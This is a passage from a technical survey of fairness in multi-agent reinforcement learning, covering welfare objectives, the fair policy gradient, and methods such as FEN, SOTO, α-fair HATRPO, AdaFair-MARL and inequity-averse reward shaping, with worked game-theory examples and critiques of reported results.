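When agents can leave, a policy can't guarantee that it will even things out later. If agent 2 leaves after the first turn of 100 rounds, it has 700 to agent 1's 1,000 and misses the turn that would have made up the difference. Departures also distort averages. If badly served users give up, the returns of those who remain look more equal, so an evaluator should include everyone who ever took part.

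When resources shrink, equal numbers of turns no longer mean equal amounts. If every reward in the Battle of the Sexes falls by 1% a round, the totals behave like discounted returns at γ = 0.99, and turns of 100 rounds divide the rewards in the ratio 9.20 to 7.80. This gap is in the rewards themselves, so it exists whatever discount factor the evaluator prefers. The best total welfare from before the decline is also no longer a valid benchmark for current welfare, because no policy can reach it any more. If the agents' own consumption caused the decline, high early returns may have reduced everyone's later returns, so the comparison should cover the whole life of the resource.

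Sharing out a fixed supply is similarly difficult when demand is uncertain, because whoever hands it out must decide how much to hold back for later arrivals. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) derives upper limits on the fairness any policy can guarantee. These limits are lowest when expected demand equals supply, where random variation in demand reduces fairness most. The ex post limit depends on the number of agents, but the ex ante limit does not. *Fair Prophets* (2026) gives a reason ex post fairness is more demanding. Ex ante fairness lets good and bad luck average out across runs, but to be fair ex post, a policy must balance each run before it knows the later values.

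Early luck can compound, and treating agents in the same current state equally then preserves its effects. In the lending simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, an applicant's credit score is the probability of repaying a loan. It rises by 0.1 after a repayment and falls by 0.1 after a default, within limits of 0.2 and 0.9. Two applicants might both start at 0.5 and keep receiving loans, but by chance one repays the first loan and the other defaults. The one who repaid then has about a 74% chance of reaching the top score before the bottom one, and the other has about a 24% chance. A bank that treats people with equal scores equally will treat these two very differently from then on. Counting loans can also mislead, since a loan that ends in default lowers the borrower's score. A valid comparison has to start before the luck occurred or be based on what the loans did for the applicants.

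Finally, the other agents may still be learning. From one agent's point of view, their changing policies are a changing environment, so a return measured last week reflects policies they no longer use. A disagreement point or a best response calculated against their old policies is out of date for the same reason. In the race for a prize, CALT rose early in training for every number of agents, then fell below the level of random play as the agents stopped exploring. An average over the whole of training would have hidden the difference between these phases. To judge a learned solution, an evaluator has to freeze all the policies and measure the returns again. If the agents keep learning after deployment, the evaluator needs to repeat the measurement, because it covers only the joint policy in use at the time.

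## Training a team on a common fairness objective

A designer who controls every agent can train them all to maximise the same objective, the welfare W(U₁, …, Uₙ) of their expected returns, so no agent needs a separate incentive to accept a fair division. If W is the sum, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the agents' rewards added together. A welfare function that gives priority to worse-off agents is not linear in the returns, so the standard methods need to be modified.

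### Why planning one state at a time fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman recursion*, which works backwards from the end of an episode. For the sum of returns, the best value available from state s at step h is

Vₕ(s) = max over a of { Σᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) }.

A controller can optimize an objective that is linear in the agents' returns by solving for each state separately, because the best way to continue from one state doesn't depend on what would have happened in another. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) points out that solving each state separately depends on this linearity.

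Suppose two agents are in state X or state Y with equal probability. In X the controller can choose rewards of (8, 1) or (3, 3). In Y the agents get (1, 8) whatever it does. If the controller considers only X and maximises the product of the rewards, it chooses (3, 3), because 9 is more than 8. The expected returns over both states are then (2, 5.5), with a product of 11. If it chooses (8, 1) instead, they are (4.5, 4.5), with a product of 20.25.

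The right choice in X therefore depends on what the agents would have received in Y. Adding past rewards to the state repairs the recursion when welfare applies to the totals of a single run, but it doesn't help here because the history on arrival in X is the same under both plans. The recursion does give the right answer for ex post welfare, since the average product over runs is 8.5 with (3, 3) and 8 with (8, 1).

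### One controller and a convex problem

The solution is to optimise how often each action occurs instead of the value of each state. Let qₕ(s, a) be the probability that the system is in state s at step h and the controller takes joint action a. Each agent's expected return is then linear in these *state-action frequencies*:

Uᵢ = Σ rᵢ(s, a) qₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and joint actions.

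The frequencies have to be non-negative and match the starting state. The probability of being in a state must also equal the probability of arriving there:

Σₐ qₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) qₕ(s, a).

These constraints are linear too. Alpha-fair and generalized Gini welfare are both concave, so maximising either over the frequencies is a *convex* problem, in which every local maximum is a global one. Standard solvers can solve it in polynomial time. To turn the solution into a policy, the controller takes action a in state s with probability qₕ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s at that step. In the example, if it chooses (8, 1) in X with probability x, the expected returns are 2 + 2.5x and 5.5 − x. Their product increases with x, so it is largest at x = 1.

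Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, gave an early method for planning with a common fairness objective. Under their criterion, *regularised maximin*, the team maximises the lowest return of any agent plus a small multiple of the average return, so that gains to better-off agents still count a little. They solved this problem both as a linear programme and as a two-player zero-sum game.

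Maximizing the lowest return can be treated as a two-player game because the lowest return equals the smallest possible weighted average of the agents' returns. One player chooses the joint policy to maximize that average, and the other chooses the weights to minimize it. For any fixed weights, the first player faces an ordinary problem with a single combined reward, so the Bellman recursion works again.

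Suppose two jobs compete for one machine and earn 3 and 1 per hour of machine time. If the controller always serves the first job, the opponent puts all the weight on the second. In equilibrium, ignoring the small average term, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so an hour has a weighted value of 0.75 whichever job gets it. The controller gives the first job a quarter of the time, and each job earns an average of 0.75 per hour.

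In tests on resource allocation, Zhang and Shah found their game-based method significantly faster than linear programming. The method plans with a known model and does not learn. Zimmer and colleagues note that the regularised maximin solution may be unfair to agents other than the worst-off. For example, if one of three agents can never get more than 2, regularised maximin ranks (2, 3, 8) above (2, 5, 5), because the lowest return is the same and the total is higher.

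### Learning the environment at the same time

Ju and colleagues extended the frequency approach to a controller that starts out knowing neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. After each episode, the controller updates its estimates and their margins of error. It then plans optimistically, assuming that every reward is at the top of its range and allowing itself to pick any transition probabilities within theirs. This favours actions it has rarely tried, since their ranges are widest. Letting the probabilities vary would normally make the problem non-convex, but they avoid this by optimising over the frequencies of state, action and next state together.

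They measure regret as the total shortfall in welfare over K episodes, compared with the best fair policy. With N agents, S states, A joint actions and H steps per episode, the leading term of their bound is

C × H² N S √(AK), ignoring logarithms.

The average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. The constant C depends on the criterion, and for alpha-fairness it is ε^(−α), where ε is a minimum return that every agent must get under every policy. The bound needs this minimum because the slope of a function such as the logarithm grows without limit as a return approaches zero. With ε = 0.1, C is 10 at α = 1 and 100,000 at α = 5. Ju and colleagues remark that C decreases as α increases, but that holds only if ε is above 1. Maximin needs no minimum return, and its constant is 1/N.

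A companion algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, without letting the controller try new actions. The algorithm subtracts the margins of error from the estimated rewards instead of adding them, so it avoids plans that look fair only because there is little data about them.

Scale is the main obstacle. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. With 100 states and 50 steps, the optimistic problem has nearly 5 trillion variables. Ju and colleagues tested their algorithm on small, randomly generated problems. For larger ones, they propose a gradient method but don't prove how fast it converges.

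More recent theory covers agents that learn from their neighbours instead of a central controller, though in a simpler setting with no state to track. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) study agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and exchange estimates over an unreliable network. Over T rounds, regret (the total shortfall) is at most of order √T when the aim is an efficient choice and T^(3/4) when the aim is Nash welfare. Halving the upper limit on the average shortfall per round therefore takes 4 times as many rounds for efficiency and 16 times as many for Nash welfare. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to fairness, but because both figures are upper limits, a better algorithm or proof might narrow the gap.

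### Separate policies and neural networks

The convex problem assumes that one controller draws the joint action. If each agent draws its own action without a shared signal, the achievable frequencies no longer form a convex set. In the Battle of the Sexes, the agents can always meet at A or always meet at B, but without a shared coin flip they cannot produce the average of the two. If both choose A with probability 1/2, each has an expected return of 4.75. The product of their returns is then only about 22.6, compared with 70 when they always meet at one place, so the objective has two separate maxima. The one a gradient method reaches depends on where it starts.

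Using neural networks makes the training problem non-convex even for a single controller. Welfare is a concave function of the frequencies, but the frequencies depend on the network's weights in a complicated way, so welfare as a function of the weights can have many local maxima. Researchers have sometimes confused concavity in the frequencies with concavity in the weights. Zimmer and colleagues, for example, call their training problem convex because the welfare functions are concave. Under their theorem, training converges to within some distance of the best welfare, which depends on the errors in estimating returns and advantages and on how much each agent ignores its effect on the others. Xu and colleagues describe the concavity assumption behind such guarantees as idealised. With neural policies, one can normally expect training to reach only a point where small changes bring no further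 improvement.

### The fair policy gradient

Training can still follow the slope of welfare. Let θₖ be the parameters of agent k's policy. Changing them can affect everyone's return, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

∇ₖ W = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ₖ Uᵢ, where wᵢ = ∂W/∂Uᵢ.

The weight wᵢ is the slope of the welfare function, or how much welfare rises per unit of extra return for agent i. The standard policy gradient theorem gives the other factor:

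∇ₖ Uᵢ = E[ Aᵢ(s, a) ∇ₖ log πₖ(aₖ | oₖ) ].

Here oₖ is what agent k observes, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur under the current policies. The *advantage* Aᵢ(s, a) is how much better agent i can expect to do after joint action a in state s than it does on average from that state. Combining the two lines gives

∇ₖ W = E[ ( Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ(s, a) ) ∇ₖ log πₖ(aₖ | oₖ) ].

Each agent makes an action more likely if the weighted sum of everyone's advantages is positive, and less likely if the sum is negative. The only change needed to an existing algorithm such as PPO is to replace the usual advantage with this sum.

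Suppose the returns are (10, 5), and an action has an advantage of 1.5 for agent 1 and −1 for agent 2.

| Welfare function | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic rule (α = 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Alpha-fair, α = 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.025 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The agents learn to take the action more often under the sum and to avoid it under all the other rules. The weights change as training proceeds. At (8, 7), the logarithmic rule's weights would be 0.125 and about 0.143, and the same action would raise welfare. Under maximin and generalized Gini welfare, the weights switch abruptly when the worse-off agent becomes the better-off one, which can make training oscillate around equality.

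In practice, the weights are computed from estimated returns. If small batches of data put agent 2's return at 2 half of the time and at 8 otherwise, its average weight under the logarithmic rule is 0.31, although its true return of 5 would give 0.2. Dividing by an estimated return introduces a bias into the estimated weight that disappears only as batches grow, although Ju and colleagues call their version of this estimate unbiased.

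### FEN

The method known as FEN, short for Fair-Efficient Network, came before most of this work on learning and took a different route. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent its own reward, built to combine efficiency and equality:

(ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here uᵢ is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the mean of these averages over all agents, c is the largest reward possible in one step and ε is 0.1. The numerator grows with the team's mean reward, while the denominator grows as the agent's average moves away from the mean in either direction. If ū/c is 0.2, an agent exactly at the mean gets 2 and one that is 50% above or below it gets 0.33, so an agent that is ahead has a reason to let others collect rewards.

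A single policy had trouble learning when to compete and when to step aside, so FEN gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. The controller chooses a sub-policy every 25 or 50 steps, and only the controller is trained on the reward above. One sub-policy maximises the agent's ordinary reward. The other three are trained to act unpredictably but in ways the controller can distinguish. After training, controllers tended to choose the reward-maximising sub-policy when their agent was below average and one of the others when it was above.

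Agents also need to know ū. When they cannot all communicate with one another, FEN uses *gossip averaging*, in which each agent starts with its own average and repeatedly moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates. Suppose three agents in a line have averages of 0, 3 and 6. With FEN's weights, each end agent moves its estimate a third of the way towards the middle agent's estimate in each round. The three estimates become 1, 3 and 5, then 1.67, 3 and 4.33, and approach the true mean of 3.

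Jiang and Lu tested FEN with five runs per task. In job scheduling, four agents on a small grid share one resource that only one can occupy at a time. In the Matthew-effect task, named after the saying that the rich get richer, ten pac-men eat ghosts, and each ghost makes the eater larger and faster. The table gives the coefficient of variation (CV) of the agents' rewards, where 0 means equal rewards.

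| Training | Resource in use | CV | Ghosts eaten | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 |
| Average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 527 | 0.86 |
| Lowest return | 47% | 0.30 | 18 | 2.04 |
| Lowest return plus 0.01 × average | 63% | 0.39 | 441 | 0.85 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 |
| FEN without the hierarchy | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 |

In job scheduling, one selfishly trained agent held the resource 88% of the time and another never got it. Under FEN, the agents' shares ranged from 18% to 28%. Fairness reduced use of the resource by 6 percentage points, since the agents need time to hand it over.

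In the Matthew-effect task, however, equality did not appear to reduce output. Under selfish training, the least successful pac-man caught 1 ghost and the most successful caught 202, while under FEN the range was 79 to 94. One giant pac-man catches ghosts quickly, but ten medium-sized ones together caught at least as many. The total rose from 791 under selfish training to 830 under FEN, but this increase is smaller than the spread between the selfish runs, so it does not reliably show that equality raised output.

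Without the hierarchy, FEN shared the ghosts as equally as the full method, with a CV of 0.06, but its pac-men ate only 251. The most successful ate 26, a third of what the least successful ate under full FEN. Training also took about 6,000 episodes instead of 300. The specially trained sub-policies mattered less than the hierarchy. When Jiang and Lu replaced them with random movement, the team still ate 834 ghosts with a CV of 0.08.

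A criterion can be a sensible way to judge outcomes and still be a poor training signal. Agents trained directly on the lowest return ate 18 ghosts, fewer than the 84 that randomly moving agents ate. The lowest return stays near zero until every agent has eaten something, so the agents can learn almost nothing from it about which actions help. Zhang and Shah's regularised maximin criterion did better, but its results in this task were still very unequal.

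Jiang and Lu prove that the optimum of FEN's reward is efficient and equal if any agent can take up resources that others leave. Zimmer and colleagues object that agents often lack equal access. Suppose agent 1 averages 0.6 and agent 2 averages 0.2, with c = 1, and agent 2 cannot reach anything that agent 1 gives up. Both get a FEN reward of 0.67. If agent 1 throws away 0.4, both average 0.2 and their FEN rewards rise to 2, although agent 2 has gained nothing.

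### SOTO

Most later methods make the trade-off explicit by optimising a stated welfare function. SOTO, by Zimmer and colleagues, applies the fair policy gradient to any such function that is differentiable. Each agent estimates advantages only for its own users and sends these estimates to the other agents, which combine them using the weights.

These shared signals are confusing early in training because a negative weighted sum can result from an agent's own poor performance or from that of others. SOTO therefore gives every agent two networks. The *self-oriented* network learns from the agent's own advantages alone. The *team-oriented* network learns from the weighted sum, and its inputs include the neighbours' estimated returns and the action probabilities that the self-oriented network proposes. An agent that has fallen behind can copy those proposed probabilities, while one that is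 ahead can learn to depart from them.

At first the agents always act on the self-oriented network. The probability that they use it falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training, and from then on they use only the team-oriented network. In the Matthew-effect task, agents learned more efficiently with this gradual switch than when the self-oriented network was trained first and the team-oriented one afterwards. Replacing the self-oriented network with an untrained one made results much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from having a larger network.

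In the same task, SOTO with generalized Gini welfare beat FEN on total output, lowest return and coefficient of variation. With alpha-fairness at α = 0.9, SOTO could beat FEN on total output and lowest return but not on coefficient of variation, which is expected because alpha-fairness allows some inequality in exchange for output. In the traffic-light simulation, the Gini version produced the lowest waiting times. Alpha-fairness could not be used there without changing the rewards, because waiting times enter as negative numbers.

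Zimmer and colleagues also tried a central network with access to all the information during training. It produced the most equal results in job scheduling, with four agents, but performed poorly with ten pac-men. The extra information makes the advantage estimates more accurate, but the network has to learn about far more combinations of observations and actions.

### Updates that cannot reduce welfare

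Following the gradient does not guarantee that welfare rises, because agents that update at the same time can make conflicting changes. Suppose that in the Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 goes to its favourite place, A, agent 2 goes to its favourite, B, and each gets 2. Agent 1 would raise both returns by switching to B, and agent 2 would raise both by switching to A. If both switch, they are still in different places and each gets 0.

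Xu and colleagues (June 2026) avoid this by updating one agent at a time in a random order, with each agent taking into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. In the example, once agent 1 has moved to B, agent 2 has no reason to leave. The objective is alpha-fair welfare with a small constant ν added to every return, so the weight on agent j's advantage is (ν + Vⱼ)^(−α), where Vⱼ is its expected return from the episode's starting state. A penalty limits how far each policy can move in one update, because the advantages describe the old policies and become unreliable as the new policies move away from them.

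They prove that fair welfare never falls from one update to the next, that it converges, and that every joint policy the process can settle on is a Nash equilibrium. Because all agents share fair welfare as their payoff, equilibrium here means that no agent could raise *welfare* by changing its policy alone. In Chicken, mutual leaving is an equilibrium in this sense, yet each driver could raise its own return from 6 to 7 by staying. If the drivers' owners could retrain them separately, the theorem would not rule out this change. The team can also settle on the worse of two equilibria, as in Stag Hunt.

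The objective also differs slightly from the one Ju and colleagues use when episodes can start in different states. Xu and colleagues calculate welfare separately for each starting state and then average it, while Ju and colleagues combine the starting states before calculating welfare. If X and Y in the earlier example are starting states, the first method chooses (3, 3) in X and the second chooses (8, 1). This is the same choice between ex post and ex ante fairness, applied to the starting state.

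The proof applies to an idealised algorithm with exact advantages and a heavy penalty on policy changes. For two agents with γ = 0.99, ν = 0.1, α = 1 and advantages of at most 1, the formula multiplies the penalty by about 8.8 million, so the policies would hardly change. The practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, simply limit the size of each step instead, and the guarantee does not apply to them.

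Xu and colleagues tested both in two 500-step games in which agents collect apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, they grow only if an agent cleans a river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, the fair versions seemed to collect slightly more apples, with a lower Gini index, than the same algorithms trained on the sum. But FMAPPO, a simpler method based on the logarithmic rule and without a comparable guarantee, matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures. In CleanUp, the fair versions collected barely more apples, and FMAPPO seemed better. The results are learning curves whose shaded bands show variation within a stretch of training rather than between separate runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

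Training became unstable when α was above 1. At α = 1.5, ignoring ν, an agent with a return of 0.5 has about 89 times the weight of one with a return of 10. If that agent is stuck or exploring badly, its noisy signal dominates everyone's updates. Smaller steps helped somewhat. The method also requires positive rewards and agents that see the full state, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice.

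### Setting a minimum level of equality

A designer can also maximise the team's return subject to a minimum standard of equality, instead of choosing a welfare function. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams that share one reward, where any unfairness lies in how the work is divided. It requires Jain's index of the agents' completed tasks to be at least a threshold τ. With three agents and τ = 0.85, a workload of (4, 2, 2) passes with an index of 0.89, while (5, 2, 2) fails with 0.82. Lowering τ to 0.55 would allow even (6, 1, 1).

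The method adds a penalty to the team's reward r:

r − λ(τ − Jain's index).

The multiplier λ starts at 0, rises while the average index is below the threshold, and falls while the average is above it. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Ekpo and colleagues use, an estimated shortfall of 0.35 raises λ by 0.0035 per update. The designer therefore sets the level of equality directly, and training adjusts the penalty to achieve it. Because the rule uses an average, an index of 1 in half of the cases can make up for 0.7 in the other half.

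The test was a simulated resuscitation in which three agents with different skills fetched equipment, performed chest compressions and gave rescue breaths. Each setting had five runs of 1.25 million steps, all using QMIX, a common algorithm for teams with a shared reward.

| Method | Task success | Final λ | Jain's index | Episodes that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 | – |
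| Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | 0.87 | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 30 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 99% |

With three agents, an index of 0.33 means that one agent did all the work. The adaptive versions shared the work more evenly and completed the task at least as often as the team without a penalty. They improved the index over the fixed penalties by a statistically significant amount at τ = 0.65 and 0.85, but not at the other two thresholds, where runs varied widely.

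The last two columns are inconsistent. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least 0.74, but it is 0.67. At τ = 0.65, every episode supposedly met the threshold, yet the average is just below it. The high satisfaction rates are therefore weak evidence that the method enforces its threshold, and it is safer to rely on the averages.

With the threshold τ set to 0.85, the penalty weight λ ended every run at 20, the method's cap. A stricter threshold or a harder task might need a larger penalty. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting λ. A fixed λ of 30, higher than any value the adaptive versions reached, achieved an index of only 0.47, so the two methods may use different forms of penalty. Running the adaptive method's own penalty with λ fixed at 20 would show whether the gain comes from adapting λ or from the form of the penalty.

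Ekpo and colleagues state that their convexity assumptions typically fail for neural policies, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy that meets the threshold, or any policy that meets it.

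## Changing the rewards of self-interested agents

Training a team on one welfare function requires control over how every agent learns, which designers often lack. When each agent learns separately from its own reward, a designer can only change that reward, usually by adding a term that depends on how the other agents are doing.

Changing agents' rewards changes the game they play. If rᵢ is agent i's original reward and Fᵢ is the added term, the agent seeks a best response under rᵢ + Fᵢ, so training can settle only on outcomes that are stable in the modified game. *Translucent Players* (2016) also describes the standard model of human fairness as a Nash equilibrium of a modified game. But the people behind the agents still receive the original rewards, so an evaluator should use those to judge efficiency and fairness. The evaluator can also use them to check whether an owner would gain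 by removing the added term and retraining their agent.

### Envy and guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The most common added term is the inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people exploit free-riding opportunities in some experiments but pay to punish free riders in others. With n agents, each of the two penalties is averaged over the others, so the modified reward of agent i is

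rᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α penalty is often called envy and the β penalty guilt.

In the textbook's Prisoner's Dilemma (−1 each for cooperating, −3 each for defecting, 0 and −5 if only one defects), the modified rewards are:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5 − 5α, −5β |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −5β, −5 − 5α | −3, −3 |

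Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if −1 ≥ −5β, which means β ≥ 0.2. Write T for the reward from defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. The general threshold, which Hashidate (2026) also gives in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, is then

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the weights are. If only one agent switches to cooperation, its reward falls from −3 to −5 − 5α, so envy makes switching even less attractive. Guilt does not help either, because two defectors already receive equal rewards.

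Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. An agent prefers to cooperate only if the other cooperates with a probability of at least

(2 + 5α)/(1 + 5α + 5β).

With guilt set at β = 0.5, cooperating gives an agent a higher adjusted reward only if the other agent cooperates more than 57% of the time without envy (α = 0), or more than 82% of the time with α = 1. Two agents that start by cooperating half the time and follow their own gradients will therefore learn to defect in both cases. From that starting point, they would learn to cooperate only if β exceeded α by more than 0.6, whereas Fehr and Schmidt argued that people's envy is stronger than their guilt.

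Plain altruism, where each agent adds a times the other's reward to its own, behaves differently. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a = 1/4. Mutual defection stops being one above a = 2/3, because an agent would then accept −5 to raise the other from −3 to 0. Between these values, both are equilibria. Hashidate studies agents that do not know how altruistic the other is, and finds that cooperation then depends more on what they believe about each other than on how altruistic they are.

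### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the model to Markov games. Agents in such games earn rewards at different times, so comparing a single step reveals little about who is ahead. The researchers therefore compare smoothed rewards,

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent sees everyone's smoothed reward and pays the envy and guilt penalties at every step.

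Smoothing changes the effect of a given weight. An apple worth 1 adds 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on to the smoothed reward over successive steps. If an agent stays ahead of all the others, each apple therefore adds a total guilt penalty of about β/(1 − γλ), ignoring further discounting. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 at γλ = 0.9 and 5 at γλ = 0.99, so in the second case eating the apple would be a net loss.

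The experiments used the two apple games described earlier, Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents that each saw a 15 × 15 area of the grid. In Cleanup, an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, an eaten apple has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step if at least three apples remain nearby, a 0.5% chance if only one does, and no chance if none do. In both games, agents can fine each other. The agent that issues the fine loses 1 unit of reward, and its target loses 50.

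Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games, and the two penalties helped in different ones:

- In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's return. Two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy had no such effect, since fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it.
- In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement and envy a much larger one. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined those that took too much.

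Hughes and colleagues attribute much of this benefit to the timing of the penalties. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, which makes the damage hard to learn from. The penalties arrive while the agent is pulling ahead of the others. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

### Cooperation without a fair division

These results are about cooperation, and a group can cooperate without dividing its rewards fairly. If two agents clean while three eat, the group's total return can be high even though the cleaners get little. Harvest's fines also waste reward, since each successful one lowers the group's total return by 51, as much as 51 apples would add.

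A smaller test shows that envy can reduce inequality by destroying rewards. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, measured how unequally agents can divide a high total reward. They trained five agents in Clean Up, a version of Cleanup with 1,000-step episodes, and repeated each setting with eight random seeds. In the most productive setting, each agent received a bonus that grew with the others' average reward. Together the agents ate 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest got nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The average was about 300 apples per agent,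 but Nash welfare, calculated as a geometric mean, was only 70.

Sometimes the highest total requires an uneven split. In Escape Room, another of their games, three of five agents must lose 1 each to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The best total is 17, with returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1. Taking turns over many episodes would give each agent an average of 3.4. But in every group that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever every time, unless the researchers added a record of past returns.

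### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

One way to build the division into each agent's reward is to let agents care about proportional changes in one another's returns. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, a February paper that preceded α-fair HATRPO, define a *fair altruistic utility*. If the agents' payoffs are p₁, …, pₙ, agent i maximises

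log pᵢ + a Σⱼ≠ᵢ log pⱼ.

At a = 0 the agent is selfish. At a = 1 all agents in effect maximise Nash welfare. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

a ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S),

or at any a if T is no larger than R.

The formula needs positive payoffs, so those in the Prisoner's Dilemma have to be shifted first. Adding 6 to every payoff gives T = 6, R = 5, S = 1 and a mutual defection payoff of 3. The threshold is then log 1.2 / log 5, or about 0.11. Adding 10 instead raises it to about 0.18, although the agents' original incentives are the same. The general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff, but in this game that would make S = 0 and leave the logarithm undefined.

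The shift can even change which equilibria exist. After adding 6, mutual defection has a product of 3 × 3 = 9, and an agent that switches alone lowers it to 1 × 6 = 6, so even agents with a = 1 can remain stuck there. After adding 10, switching alone raises the product from 49 to 50, so they would switch. Agents that maximised the plain sum would switch in both cases.

In the *fair Markov game*, expected returns replace the payoffs. Agent i's update weights its own advantage by 1/Vᵢ and each other agent j's advantage by a/Vⱼ, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from the start of the episode. If a = 0.5 and the expected returns are 10 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, agent 1 weights both advantages by 0.1, while agent 2 weights its own by 0.2 and agent 1's by 0.05.

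Xu and colleagues tested this in CleanUp with seven agents, episodes of 100 steps and 300,000 training steps. At a = 1 the agents ate about 120 apples per episode, spread fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain sum ate about 40, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two of those seven agents learned to harvest, and the coefficient would be 0.71 even if those two had split the apples equally.

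The fair agents showed that 120 apples were possible, so the group trained to maximise the sum failed to learn its own objective. The comparison therefore does not show that maximising the sum is inefficient. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent received credit for the others' apples whatever it did, which made its reward a poor guide to its own actions. Dividing by expected returns weakens the signals from other agents' apples.

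The same problem may explain why full altruism (a = 1) did worst when Xu and colleagues varied a. That group ate the fewest apples and had the highest Gini coefficient, while the group with a = 0.7 ate the most apples. The harvest also fell at a = 0.2. The exact ranking is uncertain because all the Gini coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, and the curves do not show how much results vary between separately trained groups. There is also no proof that training converges. Xu and colleagues add that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples, so the test provides little evidence about scarcity.

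### Agents with different abilities

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that someone is taking too much. That breaks down if agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agent 2 has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
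| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Agent 2 gets a lower payoff than agent 1 in every cell, so its guilt term is always zero. If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gets −6 − 5α by cooperating and −5 − 2α by defecting. Envy therefore raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, and no choice of weights makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

Agent 1 gets the higher reward in every outcome. Once its β exceeds 1/3, it prefers to cooperate whatever agent 2 does. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 then cooperates and agent 2 defects, with original rewards of (−3, −5). The gap between their rewards shrinks from 5 to 2, but their total reward is −8, which is worse than the −7 they would get from mutual cooperation.

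The paper makes three changes to inequity aversion. The first is to *normalise* each agent's smoothed reward by its own range so far:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far).

In the example, both agents' rewards become 1 for defecting alone, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation now gives the agents equal rewards, so agent 2 no longer has a gap to close by defecting. If only the comparison is normalised and the agents keep their original rewards, an agent that defects alone gains 1 but loses β to guilt, so cooperation is stable for β ≥ 1.

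The second change multiplies each agent's envy and guilt weights by a factor specific to that agent, so that agents with more influence can face a stricter standard. The third replaces global information with *local feedback*. Each agent knows the normalised rewards of the agents it can see. For every other agent, it copies the most recent estimate held by the agents it can see.

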